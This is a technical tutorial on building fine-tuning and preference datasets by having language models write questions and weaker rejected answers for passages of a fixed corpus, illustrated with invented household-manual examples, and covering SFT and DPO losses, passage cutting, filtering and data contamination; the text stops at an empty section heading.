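# Generating training questions and rejected answers from a fixed corpus with language models, and how the models contaminate the data

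## The parts of the procedure and what each is for

A language model learns to answer questions from examples of questions with good answers. Many collections of good writing, such as old cookery books or one author's letters, have no questions, though they may contain thousands of paragraphs that would make good answers. A language model can write a question that each paragraph answers, and a smaller model can then write a poorer answer to the same question. The questions, original paragraphs and poorer answers together make a dataset for supervised fine-tuning and preference training, two usual steps in turning a text predictor into an assistant.

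The *corpus* is the fixed collection of human writing, and a *passage* is a piece cut from it to serve as an answer. The *generator*, a strong and usually commercial model, writes the questions. The *weak model* writes the poorer answers, and the *student* is the model that trains on the result. Because models write the questions and the poorer answers, the dataset contains things that were not in the corpus. *Contamination* means any such thing, whether in the training data or in the tests of the student.

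### Base models and supervised fine-tuning

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, so it continues whatever text it is given. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it outputs George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and stray facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model tuned to give answers, outputs Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that a base model may also respond to a question with more questions,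 because its training text includes lists of them.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this with the same kind of training on different text. Each example is a question followed by a good answer, with special markers to show where the user's words end and the model's begin. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the loss (the number that training drives down) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

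where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to each token of the answer, given the question and the answer so far. A token to which the student gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Lambert includes an exercise that tunes a one-billion-parameter base model in this way. At the start it rambles and repeats the prompt; after a few hundred steps it answers concisely and stops.

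### Training on the corpus alone

Continued pretraining on a corpus alone, without questions, can teach a model about a field while making it worse at producing that knowledge when prompted. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) continued pretraining LLaMA-7B on biomedical abstracts, financial news and court opinions. When the model was prompted directly, its average score fell from 44.2 to 41.7 in biomedicine and from 58.6 to 57.6 in finance, but rose from 34.2 to 35.0 in law. After both the original and the further-trained model were fine-tuned on the tasks, the further-trained one did better in all three fields, so it had learned from the raw text even where its prompted scores fell. Cheng and colleagues call the loss of prompting ability drastic, which overstates these averages, but they suggest a plausible cause, which is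 that text from a single field offers few patterns of input and output to learn from.

The damage can be far worse in a model that has already learned to answer. *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) considers cases such as a firm with a new internal manual that no employee has asked about yet. When all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were updated by plain next-token training on the documents behind a set of questions, its score for overlap with the reference answers fell from 34.7 to 0.2. Applying the same training to only a small set of added weights avoided this collapse and raised the score from 34.7 to 37.2. Rewriting the sentences as instructions with responses beat plain training in 19 of 24 comparisons, though each comparison rests on a single run.

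*Physics of Language Models* (2023) points to a different obstacle. A model memorised made-up biographies word for word and then trained on questions about half of the people, but it still failed on questions about the other half. Accuracy rose when the pretraining data also included varied versions of the biographies, which suggests that the problem was how the model had stored the facts.

Questions are not always the best way to get facts out of a model, though. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that some base models recall certain facts better when completing text than their instruction-tuned versions do in a chat. For facts about area, the gap in score was 0.29. A user who only wants to look up facts might not need question-and-answer training. The procedure with questions suits a user who wants a student that replies to ordinary requests in the manner of the corpus.

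### A passage, its question and a worse answer

Take an invented case. A builder has cut 12,000 passages from public-domain household and etiquette manuals and wants a student that gives domestic advice as those manuals do. One passage, also invented, runs:

> An ink stain on a tablecloth is best treated before washing day. While the stain is wet, you can lay it over a basin and pour milk on it, changing the milk as it colours. If the ink has dried, you can rub it with lemon juice and a little salt and set it in the sun. The stain needs a rinse in cold water before you use soap, because soap will fix the ink that the lemon has loosened.

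From this the generator produces the question "How do I get an ink stain out of a white tablecloth?" The weak model receives the question without the passage and writes:

> Ink stains can be difficult to remove. First, blot the stain with a paper towel. Next, apply hairspray or rubbing alcohol and let it sit for 10 minutes. Then wash the tablecloth in hot water with detergent. If the stain is still there, repeat these steps or contact a professional cleaner.

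The passage is the *chosen answer*, and the weak model's text is the *rejected answer*. Together with the question, they form a *preference pair*. SFT needs only the question and the passage.

Here each reply is labelled by its source, without anyone comparing the two. In most preference data, a person or a model reads both and picks one. Rubbing alcohol may well be the better advice for a modern ballpoint stain, but the reply recommending it would still be labelled as worse. Labelling by source isn't limited to old manuals. Lambert notes that two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained with chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B and rejected answers from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. In the invented case, the manuals supply the chosen answers, as Qwen 3 32B did for those two models.

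Lambert says a general assistant needs around a million prompts, but that small, focused datasets can do well in narrow domains. Twelve thousand prompts is reasonable for a student model that only has to answer questions on household and social topics such as stains and visiting cards.

### The origin in machine translation

Generating an input to fit an existing output is a technique that predates chat assistants. A system that translates English into German needs sentence pairs to train on, which are scarce, while ordinary German text is plentiful. In back-translation, which Sennrich and colleagues described in 2015, a model translates German sentences into English, and the main system then trains with the machine's English as input and the human German as output. The model's mistakes therefore end up mostly in the input, and the system still learns to produce German written by people.

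Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied this to assistants in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, using human web text as the output and a model-written instruction as the input. They state two assumptions: that some human text would be an ideal reply to some request, and that a model can work out what the request was. Both easily hold for the ink passage, but the first probably fails for a preface thanking the author's sister for her patience.

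Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, later applied the idea to part of an instruction. A model looks at an existing answer and writes down constraints, such as those of style or length, that the answer already satisfies. They chose this direction because it is easier for a model to identify what a text already does than to write a text that meets given requirements, and this reason also applies to the manuals.

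### The DPO loss

SFT gives the student good answers to copy but no information about bad ones. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In the older method, trainers first fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the student's reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that the student can be trained directly on the pairs.

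Their argument starts from the best possible student under that objective, which gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the question alone. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The question-only term therefore cancels, and the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for one pair is

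$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

where $i$ is $c$ for the chosen answer and $r$ for the rejected one. The terms read as follows:

- $\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives to the whole chosen answer after the question $x$, and $\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$ is the same for the rejected answer. The logarithm of each is a sum over the answer's tokens.
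- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student from before DPO began. Each $\Delta$ thus measures, in nats, how far the student has moved on that answer since the start.
- $\beta$ sets how much a given movement counts. With a larger $\beta$ the student satisfies the loss sooner and stays closer to the frozen copy. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts.
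- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the margin, which is $\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)$, into a probability that the chosen answer wins.

At the first step the student and its frozen copy are identical, so $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are both zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If, after some training, the log-probability of the ink passage has risen by 2 nats relative to the reference model and that of the hairspray answer has fallen by 3, the passage is about 7 times as probable as before and the answer about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the implied probability that the passage is preferred is 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. Over a 100-token passage, 2 nats is an average of 0.02 per token, which a reader would hardly notice at any single word.

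The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. A student whose log-probability had fallen by 1 nat for the passage and by 6 for the rejected answer would have the same loss.

The gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's weights, raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair's contribution is multiplied by $\beta$ and by a factor that shrinks as the pair's margin grows, from 0.5 at the start to 0.38 in the example. Pairs that the student still orders wrongly therefore affect the update most. When Rafailov and colleagues tried raising one probability and lowering the other without this factor, the model produced summaries that broke down into one word repeated dozens of times.

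They also advise using the SFT model as the reference or, if there isn't one, first tuning a model on the chosen answers. For the manuals, this means running SFT on the 12,000 questions and passages, freezing a copy of the resulting model as the reference, and then running DPO. Without SFT, the reference model would assign low probability to the manuals' prose from the start.

### Loss on the answers only

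In SFT the builder normally masks the question, so that the loss counts only the answer's tokens. Lambert describes this as the usual practice, and Li and colleagues did the same. But some fine-tuning services have allowed a small weight on the question's tokens, on the theory that it steadies training when answers are short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) set out to test that theory in *Instruction Fine-tuning*. In DPO, masking the question makes no difference, because the question's probability would add the same amount to the chosen and rejected terms, and the subtraction would cancel it.

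| Part | Written by | In SFT | In DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Generator | Condition only | Condition only |
| Chosen answer | People | Student learns to reproduce it | Rises relative to the rejected answer |
| Rejected answer | Weak model | Absent | Falls relative to the chosen answer |

A foreign phrase does the most direct harm in the chosen answer, because the student learns to write it. This is a reason to leave the passages as they are rather than let the generator tidy them. When the phrase is in a masked question, the student doesn't learn to write it, but does learn to link the answer to questions phrased that way. If most of the generator's questions begin "What is the proper way to", the student may use its manual voice only for questions with that opening and reply quite differently to a person who types "ink on tablecloth help".

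DPO trains the student away from whatever distinguishes the weak model's rejected answer from the passage. In the ink pair, that includes the hairspray, the paper towel, the modern spelling of "tablecloth" and the plodding "First", "Next" and "Then". The builder may want the student to avoid only some of these.

### Three kinds of contamination

A patient reader could spot some of the contamination in the text of the questions. A question about ballpoint ink mentions an object that the manuals' writers did not know, and a question that asks for "tips" uses a modern register. The generator can also add opinions, for instance by asking why a rule about calling cards was unfair to servants when the passage only states the rule.

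Other traits leave no visible sign in the text. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher (any model whose output the student trains on) from data with no apparent connection to that trait. Even a careful reader of the 12,000 questions would not find this kind of contamination.

The remaining kind affects the measurement of the student. Suppose the builder sets aside 500 of the generated questions as a test. The student then sees the generator's phrasing in both training and testing, so a good score is weak evidence of how it would handle questions from people. A similar problem arises with a *judge*, a model that scores or compares texts, if it comes from the same family as the generator. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, cites work in which models acting as judges were inconsistent and favoured their own output. He also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates over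 preference data that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while model judgements have little noise but a strong bias. Collecting more pairs averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that all the pairs share, so a biased judge can look very reliable over 12,000 comparisons while being wrong in the same direction throughout.

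## Choosing passages and writing questions for them

The builder first has to decide where each passage begins and ends. The student learns from these boundaries how long answers are, how they open and where they stop.

### Cutting the corpus

The easiest way to choose passages is by their headings. Li and colleagues took the text under each header of a web page, including any sub-headers, and kept segments of 600 to 3,000 characters, roughly 100 to 500 words. They dropped segments with repetitive sentences and those whose header was empty, all in capitals or site navigation such as "free newsletter". The same method suits a household manual with entries like "Ink, to remove from linen", but the rule about capitals would throw away good entries because old printers often set headings in capitals.

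Continuous prose needs another method. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, cut the complete works of 30 living authors into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. A script split each book at blank lines and joined neighbouring paragraphs until they reached that length. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, divided any excerpt still over 650 words at natural breaks without deleting anything. A whole book of 50,000 to 80,000 words makes a poor training example because models handle very long inputs poorly. Short excerpts from different places also make each training batch more varied.

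Cutting a passage off carelessly can cause flaws in the student model's writing. Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) truncated the stories and articles in *Suri*, a dataset of long texts with model-written instructions, to between 2,048 and 5,024 words, so some stories lost their endings. The model they tuned on these texts sometimes left its own stories unfinished, which they attribute to the truncation. A cut can also remove a necessary exception. If a passage from an etiquette manual ended just before "unless the family is in mourning", its advice would be wrong for families in mourning.

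A grammatical passage can still depend on its neighbours. "Treat the napkins in the same way, but leave out the salt" (an invented example) is useless without the entry before it. A script can flag passages that open with "this" or "the same", or that contain "as above" or "see page". A model can then read each passage without the rest of the book and list what a stranger would need to know to understand it. The builder can merge the passage with the one before it if only one noun is missing, but should drop it if the list is long. Some text, such as a dedication or a list of plates, passes this test but contains nothing that would answer a question, so the model should also say who might ask for the passage.

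### Text that already has a question

Some texts already contain questions, such as schoolbooks written as catechisms and magazine columns that print readers' letters with the replies. The builder should keep these questions unchanged, because they come from people rather than the generator. Even a few hundred are valuable as examples in the generator's prompt or as test questions.

Victorian magazines often printed replies to correspondents without the original letters, which makes the replies harder to use. The generator has to infer the situation from the reply and may produce a bland question. If the reply is only "Your second plan is the better one", the original question can't be recovered. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) describes a similar failure. Instruction backtranslation worked on declarative web text, but on Dolly, a set of human-written tasks that often depend on supplied context,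 it produced generic instructions that lost the specific task.

### Keeping the passage or rewriting it

Even a passage that stands alone seldom reads like an assistant's reply, so Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) added a rewriting step in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*. They took documents from Dolma, an open collection of web text, then generated a question for each and scored the pairs. Next, they gave the question and the document to Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat, with the document labelled as a draft answer. They instructed the model to copy text where possible, write as an AI assistant would, and "try not to add new facts".

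They tuned Llama 2 base models on each version and tested them on 805 questions from AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark. GPT-4 judged each answer against one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The figures are the percentages of comparisons that the tuned model won.

| Answers in the training data | 7B model, 12,800 pairs | 70B model, 51,200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, best-scoring pairs only | 71.7 | 87.4 |
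| Rewritten text, all pairs | 73.4 | 90.5 |
| Rewritten text, best-scoring pairs only | 74.4 | 91.7 |

Rewriting helped more than filtering, and doing both helped most. Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the rewriter was drawing on the documents by having it answer 25,600 of the questions without them. A 70B student tuned on those answers won 87.6% of its comparisons, against 90.2% for one tuned on rewritten documents, so the documents had contributed something. On a measure of similarity between collections of text, which runs from 0 to 1, the model's own answers scored 0.03 against the web text, 0.34 against the rewrites, and 0.96 against another sample of its own answers.

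These gains were measured on a general assistant, with GPT-4 as the judge. The rewriting prompt specified an assistant's manner, which GPT-4 probably scores higher, so the results are little evidence about a student that should sound like an old manual.

Rewriting also adds new material, despite the instruction against it. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the source is a single sentence announcing that Apple has completed its purchase of the music app Shazam. The rewrite is a full press release with quotations from the chief executives of both companies, none of which appear in the source shown. In another example, the source is a news article on San Jose's light rail that mentions extensions to Mountain View and to the south and east of the city. The rewrite attributes low ridership partly to the system mainly serving downtown and nearby neighbourhoods, which the source doesn't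 support, and it ends with a paragraph that begins "In conclusion", a habit of language models. In this procedure, these additions would end up in the chosen answer.

Later pipelines differ in how much of the answer the model writes. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), a model first answers the question from its own knowledge, then revises that answer using the web text. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, instead required at least 80% of each answer to be copied from the source, and let the model add a few words at the start or make slight changes. One of their answers opens with the model's words "Diabetes has several effects, including being" and continues with text copied from a forum post, including the misspelling "accompined".

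The household manuals should stay verbatim, apart from repairs to scanning errors, page numbers and broken cross-references. A builder who also trains on ordinary assistant data can label each kind of data to keep the two styles separate. Li and colleagues added "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" to their human-written assistant examples and "Answer with knowledge from web search" to their web passages. With both sentences in the prompt at test time, the model won 66.5% of comparisons, compared with 60.0% for a model trained and tested without labels. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the evidence for the gain is modest.

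### Early methods: a trained question-writer, then a prompt

In 2023 Li and colleagues trained their own model to write questions so that they would not have to rely on a stronger one. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,200 pairs of human-written questions and answers from Open Assistant, a volunteer project. They trained it in reverse, so that it learned $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of a question $x$ given an answer $y$. This *backward model* then wrote a question for each of 502,133 web passages.

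Many of the resulting pairs were poor, so they tuned a second model on the same 3,200 pairs in the usual direction and prompted it to score each candidate from 1 to 5. They added the best pairs to the human ones, tuned a better model on the mixture, and had that model score all the candidates again. After the second round, the top set held 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total. The paper describes a five-point scale, but the cut-off for this set was 4.5.

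Their ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, show how much the selection mattered:

- A 7B model tuned on unselected pairs did not improve as the number of pairs grew. With the top set it improved steadily.
- The top set alone did not beat the human-written pairs. The two together did much better than the human-written pairs alone.
- The scorer did not need to be very accurate. On 250 pairs that one of the authors had labelled, a fifth of them good, 44% of the first scorer's picks were good, though it found only 9% of the good pairs. The second scorer reached 52% and 44%, and GPT-4 reached 88% and 92%.

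The final 65B model won 83.7% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, the highest rate at the time for a LLaMA model not trained on a stronger model's output.

A builder should not reuse the original scoring prompt unchanged. It gives at most 3 points to an answer that is helpful and complete but not written from an AI assistant's point of view, and only 1 point to some answers that draw on personal experience. The ink passage would fail under these rules because it sounds like a manual. A better rule for this corpus would score only how fully the passage answers the question.

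By 2024 a strong model could do the backward model's job from a prompt. Pham and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo long human-written texts and asked it to work out the instructions each author might have followed. Each reply had to contain a main goal and about ten constraints. The constraints covered content, such as a supportive mother and an absent father, and style, such as short, choppy sentences. The researchers told the model to include specific elements of the text but not to quote it directly. Processing the 20,000 texts, most of them thousands of words long, cost about $2,000. Three hired readers checked 30 of the pairs of texts and instructions and found that the texts fully satisfied about 87% of the constraints and partly satisfied the rest.

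A request for a chapter of a novel might come with ten constraints, but few people asking how to clean up spilled ink would list that many. One or two constraints can still be useful, especially on length. Qi and colleagues used scripts for six kinds of constraint, because a script can count words exactly and models often fail to. Their script measured the answer's length and inserted a range around it into a template sentence. If a tenth of the questions about the manuals asked for a length such as "around a hundred words", with the number taken from the passage, the student could learn to adjust the length of its answers on request.

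### Borrowing the form of real questions

In 2024, model-written questions were still worse training material than human ones. Nguyen and colleagues took 12,800 questions from each of several datasets, discarded the original answers, and had one model answer them all, so any difference between the student models tuned on these sets had to come from the questions. Backtranslated questions did better than questions from two earlier datasets, which a model had invented without a source text. They did worse than questions people had typed into ChatGPT, even when the human questions were cut down to the same average length.

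Patel and colleagues address this by taking the form of each question from a person and its content from the document. Their pipeline runs as follows:

1. They collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines and forums, and removed harmful ones and those that overlapped with common benchmarks.
2. A small model turned each query into a template by replacing its specific parts with a description. One template reads "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" The model also described the sort of document that could answer it. This gave about 18 million templates.
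3. A matching model compared each document with those descriptions and picked six templates, one for the document as a whole and five for points spread along its length.
4. Another model filled the gaps from the document and marked the excerpt that answers the question. To save computing, it wrote only the first and last words of a long excerpt, and a script copied in the rest.
5. A small judge model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and pairs below 4 were dropped.

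A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the first examples for the template and gap-filling steps. Models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were trained on those examples and did most of the work. In the largest run, the pipeline produced about 1.08 billion questions from 4.3 million templates, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of them. That is far more variety than a single prompt is likely to give. The questions are still skewed, though, because about half of them came from one collection of search-engine queries. Long, complicated templates were also hard to match and fill.

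A smaller system is enough for twelve thousand passages. A builder could collect a few hundred real queries about stains, servants, visits and meals, turn them into templates by blanking out the specific details, and have the generator choose a template that fits each passage.

### Varying the question without giving away the answer

Questions can be varied through the generator's prompt as well as with templates. The prompt in *EuroLLM-9B* (2025), the report on a multilingual open model, has the generator summarise a web page and then write an instruction of a set category. The instruction must make sense to someone who cannot see the page, which prevents a common fault. Patel and colleagues cite a question from an earlier pipeline, "What club does Helen like?", which means nothing without the story it came from.

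*HSS-Synth* (2026), a pipeline for texts in the humanities and social sciences, specifies the asker as well as the task. The generator invents a persona together with each question, so the builder does not need a list of personas. The generator could then turn a passage on calling cards into one question from a novelist checking a detail and another from someone puzzled by a great-grandmother's letters. The risk is that, in writing for a persona, the generator may add circumstances that the passage does not address.

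Several questions per passage are useful if they differ in form. Patel and colleagues generated six question-answer pairs per document and kept about three on average, each with its own excerpt as the answer. When the answer is the whole passage verbatim, all its questions share that answer, so the student sees the same text several times and may memorise it. The builder can reduce this repetition by using a different question in each pass through the data. All the questions for one passage should also go into the same split, either training or test, or the student will see test answers during training.

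The generator writes each question from the full answer, so it tends to include parts of the answer in the question. For example, a question for the ink passage might be "Can I use milk or lemon juice on an ink stain?" The student can then predict "milk" in the answer by copying it from the question, so training does little to teach it that the manual recommends milk for ink stains. The student can't copy the word at test time, because a person who asks about ink won't mention milk.

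Some builders want the question to include the passage's content. Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o describe in detail what happens in each excerpt, in the original order, including the characters and the narrative voice. The training instruction then asked for an excerpt with that content, at a given word count and in the style of the named author. Because the instruction supplied the events, the model mostly had to learn how the author tells them. That design suits a tool that rewrites a user's notes in a certain style. If the student model also has to supply the advice, the question should state only the problem.

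### A full prompt for the manuals

The prompt below, written for the invented corpus, combines these conditions.

> Below is a passage from a book of household advice. It will be used, word for word, as the answer to a question. Your task is to write the question.
>
> First decide whether the passage can stand alone. If a reader would need another part of the book to follow it, or if nobody would ask for this text, write SKIP and give the reason in one sentence.
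>
> Otherwise write three questions:
> A. a few words typed into a search box;
> B. one plain sentence;
> C. a short account of the asker's situation, followed by a question.
>
> Each question must make sense to someone who has never seen the passage. The whole passage must be a good answer to it, so do not ask about a single detail. State the problem and not the remedy: leave out every material, step and reason that the passage recommends. Do not copy four or more words in a row. Do not invent circumstances that would call for different advice. Do not mention the passage, the book or its age. Do not answer the question.
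>
> Passage: [text of the passage]

For the ink passage, a plausible output is:

> A. ink stain tablecloth how to remove
>
> B. How do I get an ink stain out of a tablecloth?
>
> C. My son knocked over a bottle of ink at dinner and some of it went on the tablecloth. Should I do something about it now, or can it wait until I do the laundry?

Question B fits best because the passage covers both wet and dried ink. Question C matches the passage's opening advice to treat the stain before washing day, but the part about dried ink doesn't apply to the asker. Question C is still usable, since people often get answers that cover slightly more than they asked.

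The earlier version of this question specified a white tablecloth, which the passage does not. A generator can change the quality of an answer by adding a detail like this to the question, even if the answer stays the same. Lemon juice and sunlight can bleach coloured cloth, so the advice is reasonable for a white tablecloth, and the student may also learn to associate it with white linen. If the question specified a red tablecloth instead, the student would learn to give harmful advice.

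The SKIP option needs its own test, on a sample that includes prefaces and indexes. If the generator never uses the option there, it is inventing questions for passages that don't answer any. Patel and colleagues had to train their gap-filling model to decline, and in about 5% of its training examples the correct output was nothing.

### Whether the resulting data works

In the largest test of such data, Patel and colleagues trained models from scratch on question-and-answer pairs alone. Each method they compared started from the same documents and used the same number of training tokens. With 300 billion tokens, a model of 1.8 billion parameters scored 33.0% on MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning questions. The same model scored 24.0% when trained on the plain documents, and 27.1% with an earlier method that appended generated questions and answers to them. The comparison with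 the earlier method is fairer, because a model trained only on plain documents has had no practice in answering questions. On AlpacaEval, the judge chose the new model's answers over the earlier method's 76% of the time.

At 7 billion parameters, the lead on MixEval was about as large, at 42.6% against 33.0% for plain documents. But on a benchmark of open-ended requests, the model trained with the new method scored 4.3 out of 10 and the one trained on plain documents scored 4.4. The final judging step also had mixed effects. With the larger corpus, the model trained on judged pairs beat the one trained on unjudged pairs in 61% of comparisons, but with a smaller corpus of 23 billion tokens it won only 46.5%.

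A model that improves on one kind of request may get worse at another. Training on *Suri* raised a 7B model's typical output from about 1,100 tokens to around 5,000. Readers checked 30 of its texts and judged that the texts fully met about two-thirds of the constraints. Qi and colleagues later tested a version of the model that had also trained on deliberately corrupted instructions. It scored 29.0 on FollowBench, a benchmark of instructions with several constraints, while a later release of the model it had started from scored 45.4. Training on long stories does not seem to have helped it with ordinary constrained requests.

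The closest evidence on training a student to write like its corpus comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues, who recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from the same brief, which contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. The researchers also had GPT-4o do the task after fine-tuning it on one author's complete works, cut into excerpts and paired with descriptions as explained above. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human and a machine excerpt without knowing which was which.

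| Readers and what they judged | Chose the prompted models | Chose the author-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA writers, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

The first column converts the paper's odds ratios to percentages, which look less dramatic. The 74% corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16. Before fine-tuning, the MFA writers clearly preferred the human imitators. After it, they preferred the machine, clearly on style and less strongly on quality. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the tuned ones. Clichés accounted for part of the MFA writers' dislike of detectable text before tuning, but this effect nearly disappeared afterward.

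The size of an author's corpus did not predict how often readers preferred the tuned model, even though one author had published two books and another supplied 22. This is encouraging for anyone who has only a few manuals. Tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81.

Several features of the study favour the tuned models. GPT-4o corrected grammar, awkward phrases and inconsistencies in their output before anyone read it, and the researchers generated a new excerpt when one left out required content or repeated the author's text. The human imitators had seen 20 excerpts, while the model had trained on every book. Each author-tuned model contributed only one excerpt, which readers compared with three human ones, so one unusually good or bad excerpt could decide an author's result.

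The study also did not vary how the instructions were written, so it cannot show whether better instructions would have improved the result. It shows that supervised fine-tuning on human passages with model-written instructions can transfer a style very well, but it tested fiction and memoir, not advice. For the household manuals, the study supports using verbatim passages and a modest corpus, but it leaves open how carefully the questions need to be written.

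The copyright status of a corpus also matters. Chakrabarty and colleagues, one of whom is a copyright scholar, argue that tuning a model on an author's copyrighted books to produce imitations should not count as fair use in the United States. Using public-domain manuals avoids that dispute.

### Choosing a generator

Current models can easily write a question for a paragraph. GPT-4-turbo wrote mostly faithful instructions for texts of several thousand words in 2024, and a 3B model could fill templates after training on good examples. Rewriting is harder. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the 70B rewriter with a 7B model, output quality fell.

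The builder should therefore choose a generator based more on a trial with the corpus than on general benchmark scores. The builder can run the same prompt on 200 passages with three or four generators, shuffle the outputs and read them without knowing which generator wrote each one. The builder can then count the questions that reveal the remedy, the questions that the passage only half answers, and the passages wrongly skipped or kept. It also helps to measure the share of questions that begin with the same three words, because an accurate generator can still be monotonous. If two generators do about equally well, using both will keep either one's phrasing from appearing throughout the dataset.

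The later evaluation will be easier to trust if the generator and the judge come from different model families. An open-weight generator will not change or disappear halfway through the work, because the builder can download it and run it. With a commercial model, the builder should record the exact version, the date, the prompt and the sampling settings. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell later whether an odd pattern in the student came from the generator.

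Terms of use can rule out an otherwise suitable generator. Providers of commercial models have commonly restricted the use of output to train competing models, and some open-weight licences carry their own conditions. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used datasets distilled from GPT models only for non-commercial research comparisons. Keeping the passages verbatim does not necessarily avoid these restrictions, since the questions and rejected answers are still model output. Whether a student that gives advice about table linen competes with a general assistant depends on the wording of the contract, and the answer may change if the builder sells access to the student or releases its weights. Terms differ between providers, and often between a provider's consumer and business services. Before generating anything, the builder should read the version that applies to the account in use, save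 a dated copy with the data, and get written permission where the wording is unclear.

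## Checking the questions against the passages and against real users

Suppose the generator answers SKIP for 3,000 of the 12,000 passages. The other 9,000 stand alone, and at three questions each they yield 27,000 questions. These counts and all later ones for the household manuals are invented.

Scripts take very little compute, so they should run before any model-based check. A script can find questions that mention "the passage" or copy four words in a row from it, but it will miss most other faults. In *IndicIPR-QA* (2026), a set of questions on Indian intellectual-property law, scripts cut 5,721 pairs written by GPT-4o to 4,689. Rules about the answer's length and its share of the source text removed nearly all of the discarded pairs, while the rule about question quality removed only 13.

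### Whether the passage answers the question

A judge model labels each question by whether its passage answers it fully, partly or not at all, and the builder keeps only the fully answered questions. This judge, like the one that later evaluates the student, should come from a different model family than the generator. The judge's selections could also introduce traits into the data that no reader can see.

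The rejection rate depends heavily on the judge. In *ALoFTRAG* (2025), a model rated its own questions from 0 to 10 and dropped those below 8, which removed only 2.4% on average. In *IndicIPR-QA*, a single judge flagged 5.0% of the pairs and an ensemble of three models flagged 0.6%. A low rate could mean that the questions are good or that the judge is lenient, so someone has to read a sample of both the kept and the rejected questions.

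For *RARE* (2026), researchers checked a model that filtered out logically flawed questions about financial, legal and patent documents. They read 120 questions that the model had rejected and 120 that it had passed, and found that 59 of the rejected questions were sound and 12 of the passed ones were flawed. The paper reports that the model caught 83.6% of the flawed questions, but that figure depends on half the sample being rejections. If the model rejected only 16% of all questions, and the shares of flawed questions among those it rejected and passed were the same as in the sample, it would catch about half of the flawed ones.

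A judge model can also miss a poor fit because it fills gaps in the passage with information from its training. It might accept the ink passage as an answer to "How do I get ink out of a carpet?", although the passage's method requires laying the stained item over a basin, which isn't possible with a carpet.

### Whether the question makes sense alone

For this check, the judge reads the question without the passage and states what the asker wants. "How long should it stay in the basin?" fails because the judge has to guess what "it" is.

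If the passages stand alone, few questions should fail for not being self-contained. *SPARK* (2026) generated questions and answers from scientific papers after dropping material that depended on figures or tables. Its later check removed 15.0% of the pairs, but only 7.9% of those removals, about 1.2% of all pairs, were for questions that were not self-contained. A strict threshold removes far more pairs. In *DKL* (2026), a judge saw the question and answer in each pair made from two books and rated the pair, and only pairs that scored 10 out of 10 were kept. This removed 26% of the pairs for one book and 32% for the other, and caught about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed.

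A clear question can still have several right answers. For example, "What should I serve for luncheon?" may have been generated from a passage about luncheon for an invalid.

### The round-trip check

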